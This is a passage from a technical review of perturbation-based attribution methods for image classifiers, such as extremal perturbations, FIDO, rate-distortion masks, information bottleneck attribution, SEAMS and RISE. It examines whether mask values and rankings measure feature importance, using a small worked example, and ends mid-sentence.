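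One can also define a ranking by its overall performance. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) defines an attribution as the order that maximises the sum of the scores of its first feature, its first two features, and so on, which amounts to maximising the insertion area. Such an order exists for every model because there are finitely many orders. In the running example it is A, B, C. Nestedness guarantees that the order is also right at each size.

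Møller and colleagues concede that nestedness is "arguably unrealistic for many real world models", but say that their method, which trains a network on top-k masks of random size, does not need it in practice. They argue that without nestedness the network still learns maps whose top features approximate the original prediction across all sizes. This is a reasonable defence of the ranking as a compromise. If someone has to choose one order and has no reason to think a user is more likely to look at some numbers of features than others, the largest average score is a sensible goal.

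Equal weights are hard to justify for photographs, though. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a set of pixels can have 50,176 sizes, and the first 500 are only one percent of them. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, a ranking could be entirely wrong about its first 500 pixels and lose no more than about 0.01 of insertion area. People mostly look at the brightest spots of a heat map, so the small sets that matter most to them have almost no influence on the ranking. Using a grid of larger patches reduces the problem, and so would giving small sets more weight in the average.

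### Limits on scores and limits on rankings

Several theorems show that one number per feature cannot describe a model whose features interact. These theorems are mostly about the sizes of the scores, and a ranking can sometimes be right even when the scores are wrong.

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) studies networks whose prediction is a sum of contributions from features or groups of features. For each set of features, it compares the sum of the set's contributions with the actual change in output when the set is inserted, then adds up the errors over all sets. The test function divides the features into three equal blocks. It gives 1 point if the first and second blocks are complete and another if the second and third are. The paper proves a lower bound on the total error of any assignment of one contribution per feature, and in its calculations the bound grows exponentially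 with the number of features. Part of this growth occurs because each additional feature doubles the number of sets in the total.

The same function has a perfect insertion ranking, which inserts the second block, then the first, then the third. A set of features scores nothing until it contains two complete neighbouring blocks. This ranking completes two such blocks as early as possible, so it has the best score at every size. The order of the features can therefore be right even though their individual contributions are bound to be wrong.

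You and colleagues also show that contributions from groups of features can remove the error entirely. If the function is a sum of m products of features, m groups are enough, so two are enough for their test function. In the running example, however, all seven parts in the split by Hama and colleagues are nonzero, so an exact description needs seven numbers, as many as there are non-empty sets of features in the original table.

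Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a broader negative result about methods that are complete and linear. For moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how the model behaves. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. A linear method's scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

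The result does not directly cover rankings chosen for their insertion area, which have no scores to add up. But Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend choosing a concrete task first, then running the model repeatedly to solve it, and that advice applies here too. A user who knows they have time for exactly two features can compare pairs directly, and in the running example would choose B and C.

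## Can masks of different sizes be combined into a ranking?

A single binary mask leaves all the features it keeps tied, but a series of masks of increasing size could break the ties. If the best mask that keeps 5 percent of an image includes part of a sheep's head, and the sheep's back is included only at 20 percent, it seems natural to rank the head higher. This works as long as each mask contains the one before it. If a feature is in a small mask but missing from a larger one, ranking it requires a further rule.

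### Fixing the area

Ruth Fong, Mandela Patrick and Andrea Vedaldi introduced extremal perturbations, a method that produces such a series, in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*. The experimenter chooses an area a, as a fraction of the image, and the optimiser looks for the smooth mask of that area that gives the highest output. The output is the class score before softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities. Blur replaces the removed content, and each pixel's mask value sets how strongly that pixel is blurred.

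The search works with a soft mask, so a penalty has to hold the mask to the chosen area and push it towards binary values. The method computes the penalty in four steps:

1. Sort all the mask values in ascending order.
2. Write down the list that a binary mask of the right area would give, which is a share 1 − a of zeros followed by a share a of ones.
3. Subtract one list from the other, square the differences and add them up.
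4. Multiply the sum by a weight λ and subtract the result from the output.

For example, with five pixels and an area of 40 percent, the target list is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. A mask with the sorted values 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 has a squared error of 0.1. A mask with 0.4 everywhere has the same total of 2, but its squared error is 1.2. The penalty therefore discourages uniform dimming, which a penalty on the sum of the mask values would allow.

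The method sorts the mask values but does not produce a ranking. In *Supplementary Materials for “Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks”*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi explain that the gradient for each sorted value goes back to the pixel it came from. The penalty pushes whichever values are currently highest towards 1 and the others towards 0. By the end, nearly all the kept pixels have the same value, apart from a soft edge around each region.

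The search starts from a mask that keeps everything and runs for 1,600 steps. The weight λ starts at 300 and doubles one third and two thirds of the way through. Fong and colleagues make λ as large as is numerically possible, so that it acts as a fixed limit on the mask's area and has little influence on which mask is chosen.

They repeat the search for areas of 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent, then take the smallest area at which the output reaches a threshold, usually the score of the full image. In theory, no smaller smooth mask can reach the threshold. In practice, they test only six areas and the search is imperfect, so a result of 20 percent means that the optimiser found a mask that reached the threshold at 20 percent but not at 5 or 10 percent.

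In one picture of a porcupine, a region covering about 15 percent of the image gets a higher porcupine score than the whole image. Blurring a region of about 20 percent lowers the score roughly as much as blurring everything. The rest of the picture therefore lowers the score on balance. This alone doesn't prevent a correct ranking, because a ranking can put pixels that lower the score last.

### Does each mask contain the smaller ones?

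The paper states that as the area grows, the method reveals the image "in order of decreasing importance", but also that "each mask is learned independently". Both can be true only if the separate searches happen to return masks that each contain the next smaller one. For exact searches without a smoothness requirement, this property is nestedness. The running example lacks it because A, the best single feature, is not in the best pair.

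Requiring masks to be smooth can prevent smaller masks from nesting inside larger ones, even in an additive model. Suppose six pixels in a row contribute 5, 5, 0, 4, 4 and 4 to the score, and every kept patch must be at least two pixels wide. The best two-pixel mask keeps the first two, for a score of 10. A three-pixel mask must be one continuous patch, and the best one keeps the last three, for a score of 12. The two masks have no pixel in common. Extremal perturbations have a similar restriction. In Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation*, one fully kept cell of the coarse mask expands into a disc that stays at full strength for about ten pixels from its centre and then fades.

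The search also has to be consistent from one area to the next. Facebook's code optimises the masks for all areas at the same time and adds up their objectives, with no term that links one mask to another. All the masks start from the same values, which may lead them to similar regions, but nothing forces each smaller mask to lie inside the larger ones.

Whether the masks nest can also depend on the game. The code offers a hybrid of the preservation and deletion games, which maximises the output on the kept region minus the output on everything else. In the running example, A has the highest hybrid score of any single feature (0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3). The pairs {A, B} and {A, C} tie for the highest score (0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4), ahead of {B, C} (0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3). Both top pairs contain A, so the hybrid masks can nest where the preservation masks cannot, but either pair retains only 0.7 of the output,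 compared with 0.9 for {B, C}.

The evidence that real masks nest is mostly visual. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* shows rows of masks covering 5, 10 and 20 percent of the image. The 5 percent masks show a banjo's fretboard and an elephant's tusk, while the 20 percent masks show more complete objects. In pictures with several impalas or spiders, larger masks include more of the animals. The supplement has similar rows for the first 50 ImageNet validation images. Most of these images reach the full score with 20 percent of their area or less, although one picture of a vulture needs 80 percent. The bars beside the masks show only the output at each area, so a reader has to judge by eye whether a larger mask leaves out part of a smaller one.

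The paper also reports that for 98.45 percent of ImageNet validation images, the score never fell as the area grew, up to the area that reached the full score. The paper concludes that networks mostly add up evidence monotonically. This result does not test whether the masks are nested, because the scores can rise while the masks change completely. In the running example, the best scores at sizes one, two and three are 0.6, 0.9 and 1, even though A drops out at size two.

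The test is also easy to pass because it compares only mask areas smaller than the one that reaches the full score. With the six listed areas, an image that reaches the full score at 5 or 10 percent gives no pair to compare, and an image that reaches it at 20 percent gives only one pair, 5 and 10 percent.

### Sweeping the penalty

Varying the size penalty in Fong and Vedaldi's original objective can also produce masks of different sizes. The table gives the score minus the penalty for the best set of each size in the running example.

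| Penalty per feature | A | B and C | A, B and C | Best mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.05 | A |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | B and C |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.85 | A, B and C |

As the penalty falls, feature A enters the mask at 0.6, drops out at 0.3 and returns at 0.1. A user who ranked features by the highest penalty at which the mask keeps them would put A first, but would put it last if they tried only penalties of 0.2 and below.

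A penalty can also skip sizes. If A alone scored 0.4 instead of 0.6, it would still be the best single feature, but no penalty would select it. With a penalty above 0.45, the best mask would be empty, and with one just below 0.45, it would keep both B and C. In general, a penalty never selects a size whose best score lies below the straight line between the best scores of a smaller and a larger size. Fixing the area avoids this problem because the search is then for the best mask of a given size.

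Fong and colleagues raise the more practical objection that output, area and smoothness have no common unit, so nobody can say what a given penalty means or compare masks made with different penalties. *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta, 2021) also replaces the penalty with a limit on mask size, because finding the penalty that gives a desired size takes manual tuning.

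### Combining masks that disagree

If the masks nest, there is little to decide. The features in the smallest mask are in every larger one as well, so counting masks gives the same order as noting when each feature first enters. When the masks don't nest, the result depends on the rule for combining them. Four rules give four different results in the running example, using the best mask of each size:

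| Rule | Result | Score of top feature | Score of top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the masks that contain each feature | all three tied | undecided | undecided |
| Rank by the size at which a feature first enters | A, then B and C tied | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Start small and never remove a feature | A, B, C | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Start large and never bring a feature back | B, C, A | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Counting how many masks contain each feature doesn't rank the features here. A is in the masks of sizes one and three, and B and C are in those of sizes two and three, so each feature gets a count of 2. An arbitrary choice of sizes can determine the order. A ranks first if only sizes one and three are used, but B and C tie for first if only sizes two and three are used. The count also ignores mask size, so a feature that matters only in small masks can look the same as one that matters only in large masks.

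Ranking by first entry keeps the information about small masks but ignores what happens after a feature enters. Suppose that A alone scores 0.31, barely more than B or C, and all the other scores stay the same. A still enters first, so the ranking is A, B, C, with scores of 0.31, 0.7 and 1. The ranking B, C, A scores 0.3, 0.9 and 1, which is only 0.01 lower at the first size but 0.2 higher at the second. On a real image, a mistake in the smallest mask would have the same effect, because a pixel that enters by accident keeps its high rank.

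Forcing the masks to nest guarantees a consistent order, but at least one mask may no longer be the best of its size. Growing the mask keeps the best single feature, while shrinking it keeps the best pair. Another option is to choose all the nested masks together to maximise their average score. If there is a mask for every size, this amounts to maximising the insertion area, which gives the order A, B, C in the example.

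With only a few mask sizes, many pixels remain tied even if the masks nest perfectly. Six masks divide an image into at most seven tiers. If the smallest mask covers 5 percent of a 224 by 224 image, the top tier holds about 2,500 tied pixels, and a user who wants the best 500 can't tell which they are.

Fong and colleagues also apply their method to the 528 channels of an intermediate layer in GoogLeNet, an image classifier, where each channel responds to its own kind of pattern. For each class, they average the selected channel masks over all the validation images and take the channel with the highest average. Averaging turns nearly binary masks into a graded score, but the score measures how regularly a channel is selected across pictures, so a channel that is decisive in only one unusual picture would score low.

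### Tests of combined masks

In the pointing game, a method scores a hit if the highest point of its map lies on the object. Facebook's benchmark code also counts a point within 15 pixels of the object. A binary mask has no single highest point, so Fong and colleagues combined masks of different sizes into one map. For the VOC photographs, they added up masks with areas of 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 percent of the image, then blurred the sum with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation was 9 percent of the image's shorter side. For COCO, which has smaller objects, they used areas from 1.8 to 10 percent.

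On VOC, the summed masks hit the object 88.0 percent of the time for the classifier VGG16, the best result in the comparison. RISE reached 86.9 percent. For ResNet50, the summed masks reached 88.9 percent, behind two methods that trace the prediction back through the network, the better of which reached 90.7. The conference version, which used the hybrid game, gives 88.7 percent for VGG16 and 86.3 for ResNet50. Always pointing at the centre of the picture scores 69.6 percent.

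These figures show that summed masks locate objects well, but they are weak evidence about the ranking because the pointing game compares only one point per map with a human annotation. The blur also affects where that point falls, so without results for a single blurred mask, we cannot tell whether summing several sizes helped.

Macdonald and colleagues ran a more informative comparison that tests the whole order on the model itself. They looked for masks that keep some features, replace the rest with Gaussian noise, and minimise the distortion, which is the average squared change in the output. The mask values can add up to at most k. At each step, the optimiser finds up to k features whose mask values would reduce distortion fastest if raised, then moves the mask part of the way towards one that keeps only those features.

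They compared three ways to get an order: sorting a soft mask made for one size, averaging masks made for several sizes, and optimising the order directly for the average distortion over all sizes. To test an order, they kept more and more of its top features, replaced the rest with noise and measured the distortion. On 50 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, each with 784 pixels, masks made for a single size did well at that size and worse at others. The averaged masks came close to the best single-size mask at each size. The directly optimised order did best overall.

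The second test used colour photographs from the STL-10 collection, with 150,528 input values per image. Averaging 15 masks beat the older version with a size penalty at every size. Macdonald and colleagues attribute erratic results between 30 and 70 percent to the fact that the largest mask covered only about a third of the values. They did not run the direct method on these photographs because the problem was too large. That method uses a square table with a row and a column for every input value, which here would have more than 22 billion entries.

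Averaging probably worked well because the masks hardly conflicted. Macdonald and colleagues report that larger masks added features without much change to those already selected. In an image of a monkey, for example, the small masks marked parts of the face and body, and larger ones added more of the body and the tail. This is better evidence that the masks were nearly nested than rising scores are, but it comes from inspecting the maps. The test curves are averages over 50 images, so a few images with a conflict like the one between A and {B, C} could easily go unnoticed.

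Some later comparisons do not test the combination of sizes. Møller and colleagues include extremal perturbations as a baseline, under the name Smooth Pixel Mask, but use only a single area of 10 percent. This is also the default in Facebook's code, so a user who doesn't change the setting gets only one mask.

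## Can the strength of a soft mask measure importance?

A soft mask gives every feature a value between 0 and 1, so a single mask is enough to rank the features by value, without combining masks of several sizes. For example, a patch of the sheep's head might get 0.7 and a patch of fleece 0.4. Whether this means the head matters more depends on what the value does to the input and why the optimisation produced it. The value can be the probability of keeping the feature, the share of the original in a mixture, or the amount of signal that remains after adding noise.

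### Probabilities of keeping a feature

Suppose that the experimenter keeps each feature i with probability p(i), independently of the others, and otherwise replaces it. The target model then only receives features that are fully present or fully replaced. Let F be the average retained score over these random deletions. For any feature i,

F = p(i) · (average score with i kept) + (1 − p(i)) · (average score with i replaced)

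Neither average depends on p(i), so F is a straight line in p(i) as long as the other probabilities stay fixed. Its slope is the difference between the two averages, which is the marginal effect g(i) of the feature. If every kept feature costs a price λ, the optimiser maximises

F − λ · (sum of all probabilities)

and the slope of this objective in p(i) is g(i) − λ. If the slope is positive, the best value of p(i) is 1, and if it is negative, the best value is 0. If it is exactly 0, all values are equally good. We can therefore take any mask and move its probabilities to 0 or 1, one at a time, without ever lowering the objective, so at least one of the best masks is binary. *Smoothing Binary Optimization* (2025) gives the general result: replacing a function of binary choices with its average over independent random choices leaves the minimum unchanged.

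An intermediate value must therefore have some other cause, such as a tie. In the running example with a penalty of 0.1, the sets {B, C} and {A, B, C} both have an objective of 0.7. If the mask values of B and C are 1, then A can have any mask value, and a value of 0.7 would not indicate that A is more important than a value of 0.2 would.

Another cause is an unfinished search. Suppose that the penalty is 0.2, all three probabilities start at 0.5, and the optimiser takes small steps along the gradient. A's probability rises fastest at first and climbs to about 0.74. But as B and C become more likely to be present, A adds less to the score, and its probability eventually falls to 0 while theirs rise to 1. An optimiser that stopped early would rank A first.

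Additional penalties can also produce intermediate mask values. If a smoothness penalty squares the differences between neighbouring mask values, a pixel that doesn't affect the model's output gets a value of nearly 0.5 when it lies between a kept pixel and a removed one.

### Adding an entropy term

One can also reward intermediate values deliberately. The entropy of a probability p measures how uncertain the choice is:

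−p · ln p − (1 − p) · ln(1 − p)

It is 0 at p = 0 and p = 1 and largest at p = 0.5. If the objective includes the sum of these entropies with a weight t, its slope in p(i) becomes g(i) − λ − t · ln(p(i) / (1 − p(i))). The logarithm in this expression is called the logit of p(i). At the optimum the slope is 0, so

logit p(i) = (g(i) − λ) / t

The mask is now graded. A feature's probability is above 0.5 if its marginal effect, g(i), exceeds the penalty λ, and a larger effect gives a higher probability. In an additive model, g(i) is the feature's fixed contribution, so the probabilities rank the features correctly. Anyone who knows t and λ can also calculate the contributions from the probabilities.

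When features interact, g(i) depends on the other features' probabilities, which depend on t. The following table gives the solutions for the running example with a penalty of 0.2.

| Entropy weight t | A | B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.94 |

The order reverses as t falls. With a large t, all probabilities stay near 0.5, so each feature's effect is an average over nearly all combinations of the others, and A has the largest average effect. With a small t, B and C are almost always present, and A adds little to them. The model and the penalty are the same in every row, so the experimenter's choice of t determines which feature ranks first.

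*Energy-Based Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) connects this kind of optimisation to older measures of importance. It scores features by iterating towards the optimum of an entropy-based objective. A single step of this iteration gives classical scores from game theory, including the Shapley value, on which SHAP is based.

The entropy term recovers some information that a binary mask loses. At this penalty, the best binary mask gives A a 0, the same value it would give if the model ignored A. With t = 0.1, the soft mask gives A 0.34 and gives a feature that the model ignores 0.12.

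### Learned dropout rates

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, learn a probability for every pixel without an entropy term. They call the method FIDO, because it fills in a region that it drops out. At each step it draws a batch of binary masks, fills the removed pixels with a generative model that continues the surrounding picture, and adjusts the probabilities. In the main experiments the goal is to maximise the average of

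log-odds of the class − λ · number of pixels kept

where the log-odds are the logit of the class probability. The printed formula instead penalises the number of pixels removed, which would favour keeping the whole image. The published maps are sparse, so this is probably a slip in the notation.

A value of 0.7 in a FIDO map means that the learned distribution keeps the pixel in 70 percent of its masks. It doesn't measure the pixel's share of any total or how far the log-odds would fall without the pixel. If every pixel had its own probability, neither term of the objective would be better at 0.7 than at both 0 and 1.

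Several features of the search can leave intermediate values. All probabilities start at 0.5, the search ends after 300 batches, and FIDO has a smoothness penalty. Adam, the optimiser that FIDO uses, also scales the steps for each pixel separately, so a pixel with a small but steady effect can move about as fast as one with a large effect. *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021), which builds on FIDO, subtracts 0.5 from the probabilities for display, so those below the starting point become negative. A negative value on such a map means only that the learned masks drop the pixel more often than they keep it, though readers could easily mistake it for evidence against the class.

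An intermediate probability is the true optimum in one case, when pixels share a probability. FIDO learns a 56 by 56 grid of probabilities and enlarges it to 224 by 224, so neighbouring pixels share values. Suppose that two pixels share a probability q and that either one alone gives the full score of 1. The average score is then 1 − (1 − q)², and with a penalty of 0.2 for each pixel kept, the best q is 0.8. That value measures redundancy, because the best q would be 1 if the model needed both pixels.

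Chang and colleagues used the probabilities both to select pixels and to rank them. To locate objects, they kept all pixels with a probability above 0.5. To test the ranking, they replaced pixels from the highest probability down in 1,533 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and counted how many it took to lower the log-odds by a given share. FIDO with its strongest generative model needed fewer pixels than the masks of Fong and Vedaldi. The same generative model filled in the pixels during the test, which may have helped FIDO, but FIDO also did better with two other ways of filling them in from their surroundings. This is reasonable evidence that high-probability pixels matter more than low-probability ones, but because the test uses only the order of the probabilities, it doesn't show whether a larger difference in probability means a larger difference in importance.

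### Mixing a feature with noise

Fong and Vedaldi's soft masks dim or blur a feature instead of keeping it at random, so the network receives a mixture. Its output need not change linearly with the mask value. For example, suppose that feature X adds 0.6 to the score once its mask value reaches 0.5, while feature Y adds 0.3 once its value reaches 0.8. Suppose also that the mask carries a penalty of 0.2 per unit. Raising either value past its threshold increases the penalty without raising the score, so the best mask gives X 0.5 and Y 0.8, even though Y is less important.

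Some objectives for mixtures do give grades with a definite meaning. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, borrow theirs from data compression, where one gives up some accuracy to store a shorter description. They keep a set S, replace everything else with random noise, and define the distortion as

D(S) = average of ½ · (original output − output with noise)²

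The aim is to find the smallest set whose distortion stays below a chosen limit. They prove that even approximating its size is hard: unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a result much better than keeping every feature. They therefore turn to a soft mask s, replace each feature with s · original + (1 − s) · noise, and minimise

D(s) + λ · (sum of all mask values)

A simple case shows what s measures. Take a linear model with independent noise for each feature, and suppose that every feature happens to have the average value of its noise. Replacing feature i completely would then add some amount of variance V(i) to the output. At mask value s, the noise is only 1 − s times as strong, so the variance is (1 − s)² · V(i). The best value is

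s(i) = 1 − λ / V(i)

or 0 if V(i) is smaller than λ. A value of 0.7 therefore means that fully randomising the feature would add variance of about 3.3 times the price. Values of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to 2, 4 and 10 times the price, so differences near the top of the scale are much larger than they look.

In this case the mask values rank the features correctly, and a user who knows λ can recover V(i). But V(i) measures the disturbance that noise causes, so two features with equal weights get different values if one has more variable noise. When the features' values differ from the average of their noise, the distortion also contains a shared term, in which positive and negative effects can cancel. A neural network adds further interactions, so no formula links the mask value to a single feature's effect.

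The 2019 paper tests the order by starting from pure noise and restoring the features with the highest values first. On handwritten digits from MNIST, the distortion fell faster than with any other method compared. On the STL-10 photographs it fell fastest at the start, but other methods did better once more of the image was visible. Macdonald and colleagues expected this because their scores are sparse and not designed for large sets. All the features at 0 are tied, and the test orders them at random. The 2021 follow-up found the same limitation in masks made for a single size. The test also measures nearly the same quantity that the method minimises.

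*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) extends the approach to any differentiable model and applies it to audio and simulations of cities, but the mask values still depend on the noise and distortion measure chosen.

### Does a higher mask value mean more importance?

Other methods use the mask values directly as importance scores. In *NeuroMask* (Alzantot, Widdicombe and colleagues, 2019), a value of 1 marks a strongly relevant pixel and 0 an irrelevant one. Its evidence is a set of example maps for CIFAR-10 photographs and a visual comparison with other methods on ImageNet photographs. Neither can show whether a pixel with a value of 0.8 matters more than one with 0.6.

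Peng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Dynamic Masks for Visual Explanation of Neural Networks*, also claim that more important regions get higher mask values, and refer to a supplement for the reason. They fit each mask by minimising the squared difference between the class outputs for the masked and full images, plus a penalty on the average mask value.

In a linear model, this objective does not support the claim. Suppose that three features contribute 3, 2 and 1 to the output, that masking multiplies each contribution by the feature's mask value, and that the penalty per unit of mask is 1. The best mask values are then 1, 1 and 0.5. The first two features get the same value, although the first contributes 50 percent more than the second. In general, features with contributions above some cut-off get 1, those below it get 0, and only features exactly at the cut-off can get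 a value in between. The rate-distortion objective avoids this problem because independent noise adds a separate squared term for each feature.

The final map, however, combines many masks. For photographs of birds, Peng and colleagues train masks on six coarse grids, from 6 by 6 to 11 by 11 cells, and use each one to guide finer masks. They add up all the masks, remove values below a threshold and rescale the rest to between 0 and 1. Then they cover the region they have found and search the rest of the image in the same way, for three rounds in total, and combine the three maps in a weighted average. Adding the masks can break ties within each one, much as adding masks of different sizes does. But part of the ranking is built in, because the weights in the average cannot increase from one round to the next.

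Peng and colleagues tested their combined maps on 2,000 bird photographs with a ResNet50 classifier. The maps had an insertion area of 0.819, compared with 0.808 for the best competitor, and a deletion area of 0.045, compared with 0.052. These small but consistent advantages support the order in which the final map ranks pixels. Peng and colleagues left RISE out of the comparison because, they argue, methods that perturb the input can exploit weaknesses of the network. But their own method also perturbs the input, as do Fong and Vedaldi's masks, which they included. RISE would have been a useful rival because it did almost as well as the new maps when only the top 20 percent of pixels remained. The average relative drop in output was 31.2 percent for RISE and 30.1 percent for the new maps.

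Peng and colleagues also measured the share of the map's total value that lies on the bird. It was 58.0 percent, compared with 57.4 percent for the next best method. This share is only weak evidence of what the classifier uses. None of the tests checks whether a pixel with twice the value has a larger effect, or whether the values within a single mask are in the right order.

### Counting importance in bits

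Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, do not treat the mask value as the importance score. Their method, information bottleneck attribution, adds noise inside the network. At an intermediate layer, it replaces each activation, meaning one of the numbers that the layer computes, with

m · activation + (1 − m) · noise

The noise has the mean and variance that this activation usually has across images, so at m = 0 the next layer receives a typical value with no information about the picture. For each image, the optimiser chooses the mask values to minimise

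classification error + β · information that passes through

where β sets the price of information. Schulz and colleagues measure the information by how far the distribution of the noisy activation departs from that of pure noise. With both distributions normal, a standard formula gives the information in bits for one activation:

[−ln(1 − m) + ½ · ((1 − m)² + m² · r² − 1)] / ln 2

Here r is the distance of the activation from its mean, in standard deviations. With m = 0.7, the mask lets through about 1.1 bits for an activation at its mean and about 2.5 bits for one two standard deviations away. The same mask value can therefore let through different amounts of information. The heat map shows the total bits over all channels at each location, enlarged to the size of the image.

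The bits are an upper bound on the information that passes through, because the calculation treats the activations as independent. If a region has zero bits and the network still classifies the noisy version correctly, the prediction does not need the region's information at that layer. Most heat maps offer a weaker guarantee. The network may still use the region when there is no noise, as Schulz and colleagues note. For example, if a picture contains several instances of an object, the optimiser may discard some of them.

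The number of bits in a region measures how much signal the optimiser let through. The output may need only part of that signal, so a positive number doesn't show how much the output depends on the region. The number also depends on β. If the layer has k activations, setting β to 1000/k or more discards all information and makes the map uniform, while 0.1/k gives a map that resembles the one at 1/k but has more bits everywhere. The search also takes only ten steps, starting from a mask that passes almost everything, so some bits may remain only because the search ended before removing them. Although the scale has a unit, two maps are comparable only if they use the same layer and β.

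Schulz and colleagues tested the order by dividing images into tiles and replacing them, once from most to least relevant and once in reverse. They measured the area between the two resulting curves. With tiles of 14 by 14 pixels, their best setting scored 0.585 on VGG16, and the strongest competitor, GuidedGrad-CAM, scored 0.576. On ResNet-50, the best setting scored 0.573 and GuidedGrad-CAM 0.577. They had chosen their method's settings using the same measure, so these near-ties do not show that it ranks tiles better.

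They also tested the sizes of the scores by removing random sets of pixels and correlating each set's total score with the drop in output. Their method did best on both networks once the sets covered more than 2 percent of the image. But even with tiles of 8 by 8 pixels, most correlations reached only about 30 percent of the scale, so the bits predicted the size of the drop only weakly. Occlusion with patches of the same size did perfectly on small sets, because its scores are the measured drops for single tiles.

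### A ranking from the median of three masks

In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) introduce SEAMS, which looks for the few pixels that preserve a chosen output of a model. The mask mixes the original image with a heavily blurred copy and a distorted copy. The objective is the squared change in output plus a penalty on a learned budget, which limits the average mask value. SEAMS divides this budget among all the pixels and cuts any value above 1 to 1. As a result, the masks are "typically close to binary". Trędowicz and colleagues warn against reading them as importance maps in the usual sense.

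The comparison of SEAMS with ranking methods uses three runs of the search per image, takes the median of the three values for each pixel, and sorts the pixels by that median. Results vary between runs. For one classifier, the regions from two runs shared only about 62 percent of their combined area. The median reduces this randomness but adds few intermediate values. With three binary masks it is a majority vote, so a pixel gets a value of 1 whether two or all three runs keep it. An average would separate these cases. Most of the order must therefore come from the soft edges of the masks and from small values that the search has not yet pushed to 0.

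The results are strong on some tests and mediocre on others. The table shows them for two image classifiers, ViT-B/16 and DeiT-III-B/16. The test in the first row removes the least relevant pixels first and replaces them with the average colour. The other rows use ROAD, which fills removed pixels by interpolating from their neighbours.

| Test | SEAMS | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Area when the least relevant pixels go first, average colour (higher is better) | 68.1 and 71.6 | 61.9 and 65.3 |
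| Class probability with the top 10 percent kept, ROAD (higher is better) | 74.2 and 76.3 | 56.4 and 58.9 |
| Area when the least relevant pixels go first, ROAD (higher is better) | 80.2 and 85.1 | 83.1 and 85.6 |
| Area when the most relevant pixels go first, ROAD (lower is better) | 39.7 and 39.2 | 23.2 and 23.7 |

SEAMS scores far better than the other methods when only a small part of the image is kept, which is close to what it optimises. When the most relevant pixels are removed first, it ranks fourth on one classifier and third on the other. This may partly reflect the difference between the preservation and deletion games. In a picture with several strawberries, SEAMS often marks only one or two because they are enough for the classifier, so removing them leaves the others in place. A poor deletion score therefore doesn't prove that SEAMS orders pixels badly for preservation, but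 its ranking is not a reliable guide to which pixels to remove.

Even the large lead with 10 percent of pixels needs some caution, because part of a good score can come from how the pixels are spread out. Interpolation can restore much of a picture from evenly scattered pixels. In a separate test on a smaller classifier, SEAMS retained a class probability of 58.8 percent with its top 10 percent of pixels, while a random scatter of pixels retained 51.6 percent and Integrated Gradients only 28.3 percent.

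Trędowicz and colleagues also varied the length of the search on 100 images, which gives the most direct evidence about the grades. The top 10 percent of pixels retained a class probability of 79.6 percent after 50 steps, but only 73.1 percent after 500. They explain that a longer search makes the mask sparser, so it ranks fewer pixels, and the top 10 percent then includes some whose values are almost 0. More steps did improve the area in the first test, from 64.9 to 68.3, so stopping early is not better in every respect. But some of the useful ranking in these masks evidently comes from an unfinished search, and it weakens as the optimiser gets closer to its goal.

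## What do averages over many deletions measure?

Other methods combine the target model's outputs on many masked versions of the input into a score for each feature, rather than searching for a best mask. They therefore always return graded scores.

Many of these methods are more alike than their names suggest. In the classification by Covert and colleagues, occlusion and RISE both set removed pixels to zero and measure the model's prediction. They differ only in the formula that turns retained scores into grades. SHAP uses a different formula and, instead of setting missing features to zero, averages the output over values they could take. In the running example, every formula uses the same eight retained scores, so any difference in the result comes from the formula.

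### Removing one feature at a time

The simplest formula compares the full input with an input that lacks one feature:

removal score of i = v(all features) − v(all features except i)

Sliding-window occlusion, which Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus introduced in 2014, applies this idea to square regions of a photograph. Petsiuk and colleagues used a square of 64 by 64 pixels and moved it 8 pixels at a time. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the square fits in 21 positions in each direction, so the model runs 441 times.

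In the running example, removing A lowers the output from 1 to 0.9, so A gets 0.1. Removing B or C alone lowers it to 0.7, so each gets 0.3. Each score is simply the drop in output when one feature is removed and the others stay, so anyone can check it with a single run.

Each removal score describes only the first step of a deletion, so the scores don't predict the effect of removing several features together. Removing A and B lowers the output by 0.7, although their scores add up to 0.4. Removing B and C lowers it by only 0.4, although their scores add up to 0.6. For the same reason, the scores give a poor order of deletion. They put B and C ahead of A, and that order has the worst deletion area.

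Covert and colleagues also list the reverse formula, which adds each feature by itself to an empty input. It gives A a score of 0.6 and gives B and C 0.3 each, so A moves from last place to first.

### RISE

RISE deletes features in random combinations. A feature's score is the average output over the masks that keep it:

RISE score of i = average of v(S) over random sets S that contain i

If each feature has a one-half chance of staying, all sets are equally likely. The four sets that contain A have scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 1, so A's average is 0.75. The four that contain B have scores of 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, so B's average is 0.725, and so is C's. RISE therefore ranks A slightly ahead of B and C.

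A photograph has far too many sets to average, so Petsiuk and colleagues drew 4,000 random masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. They avoided masking pixels independently, because a scatter of small changes can cause large swings in the output. Instead they made each mask in three steps:

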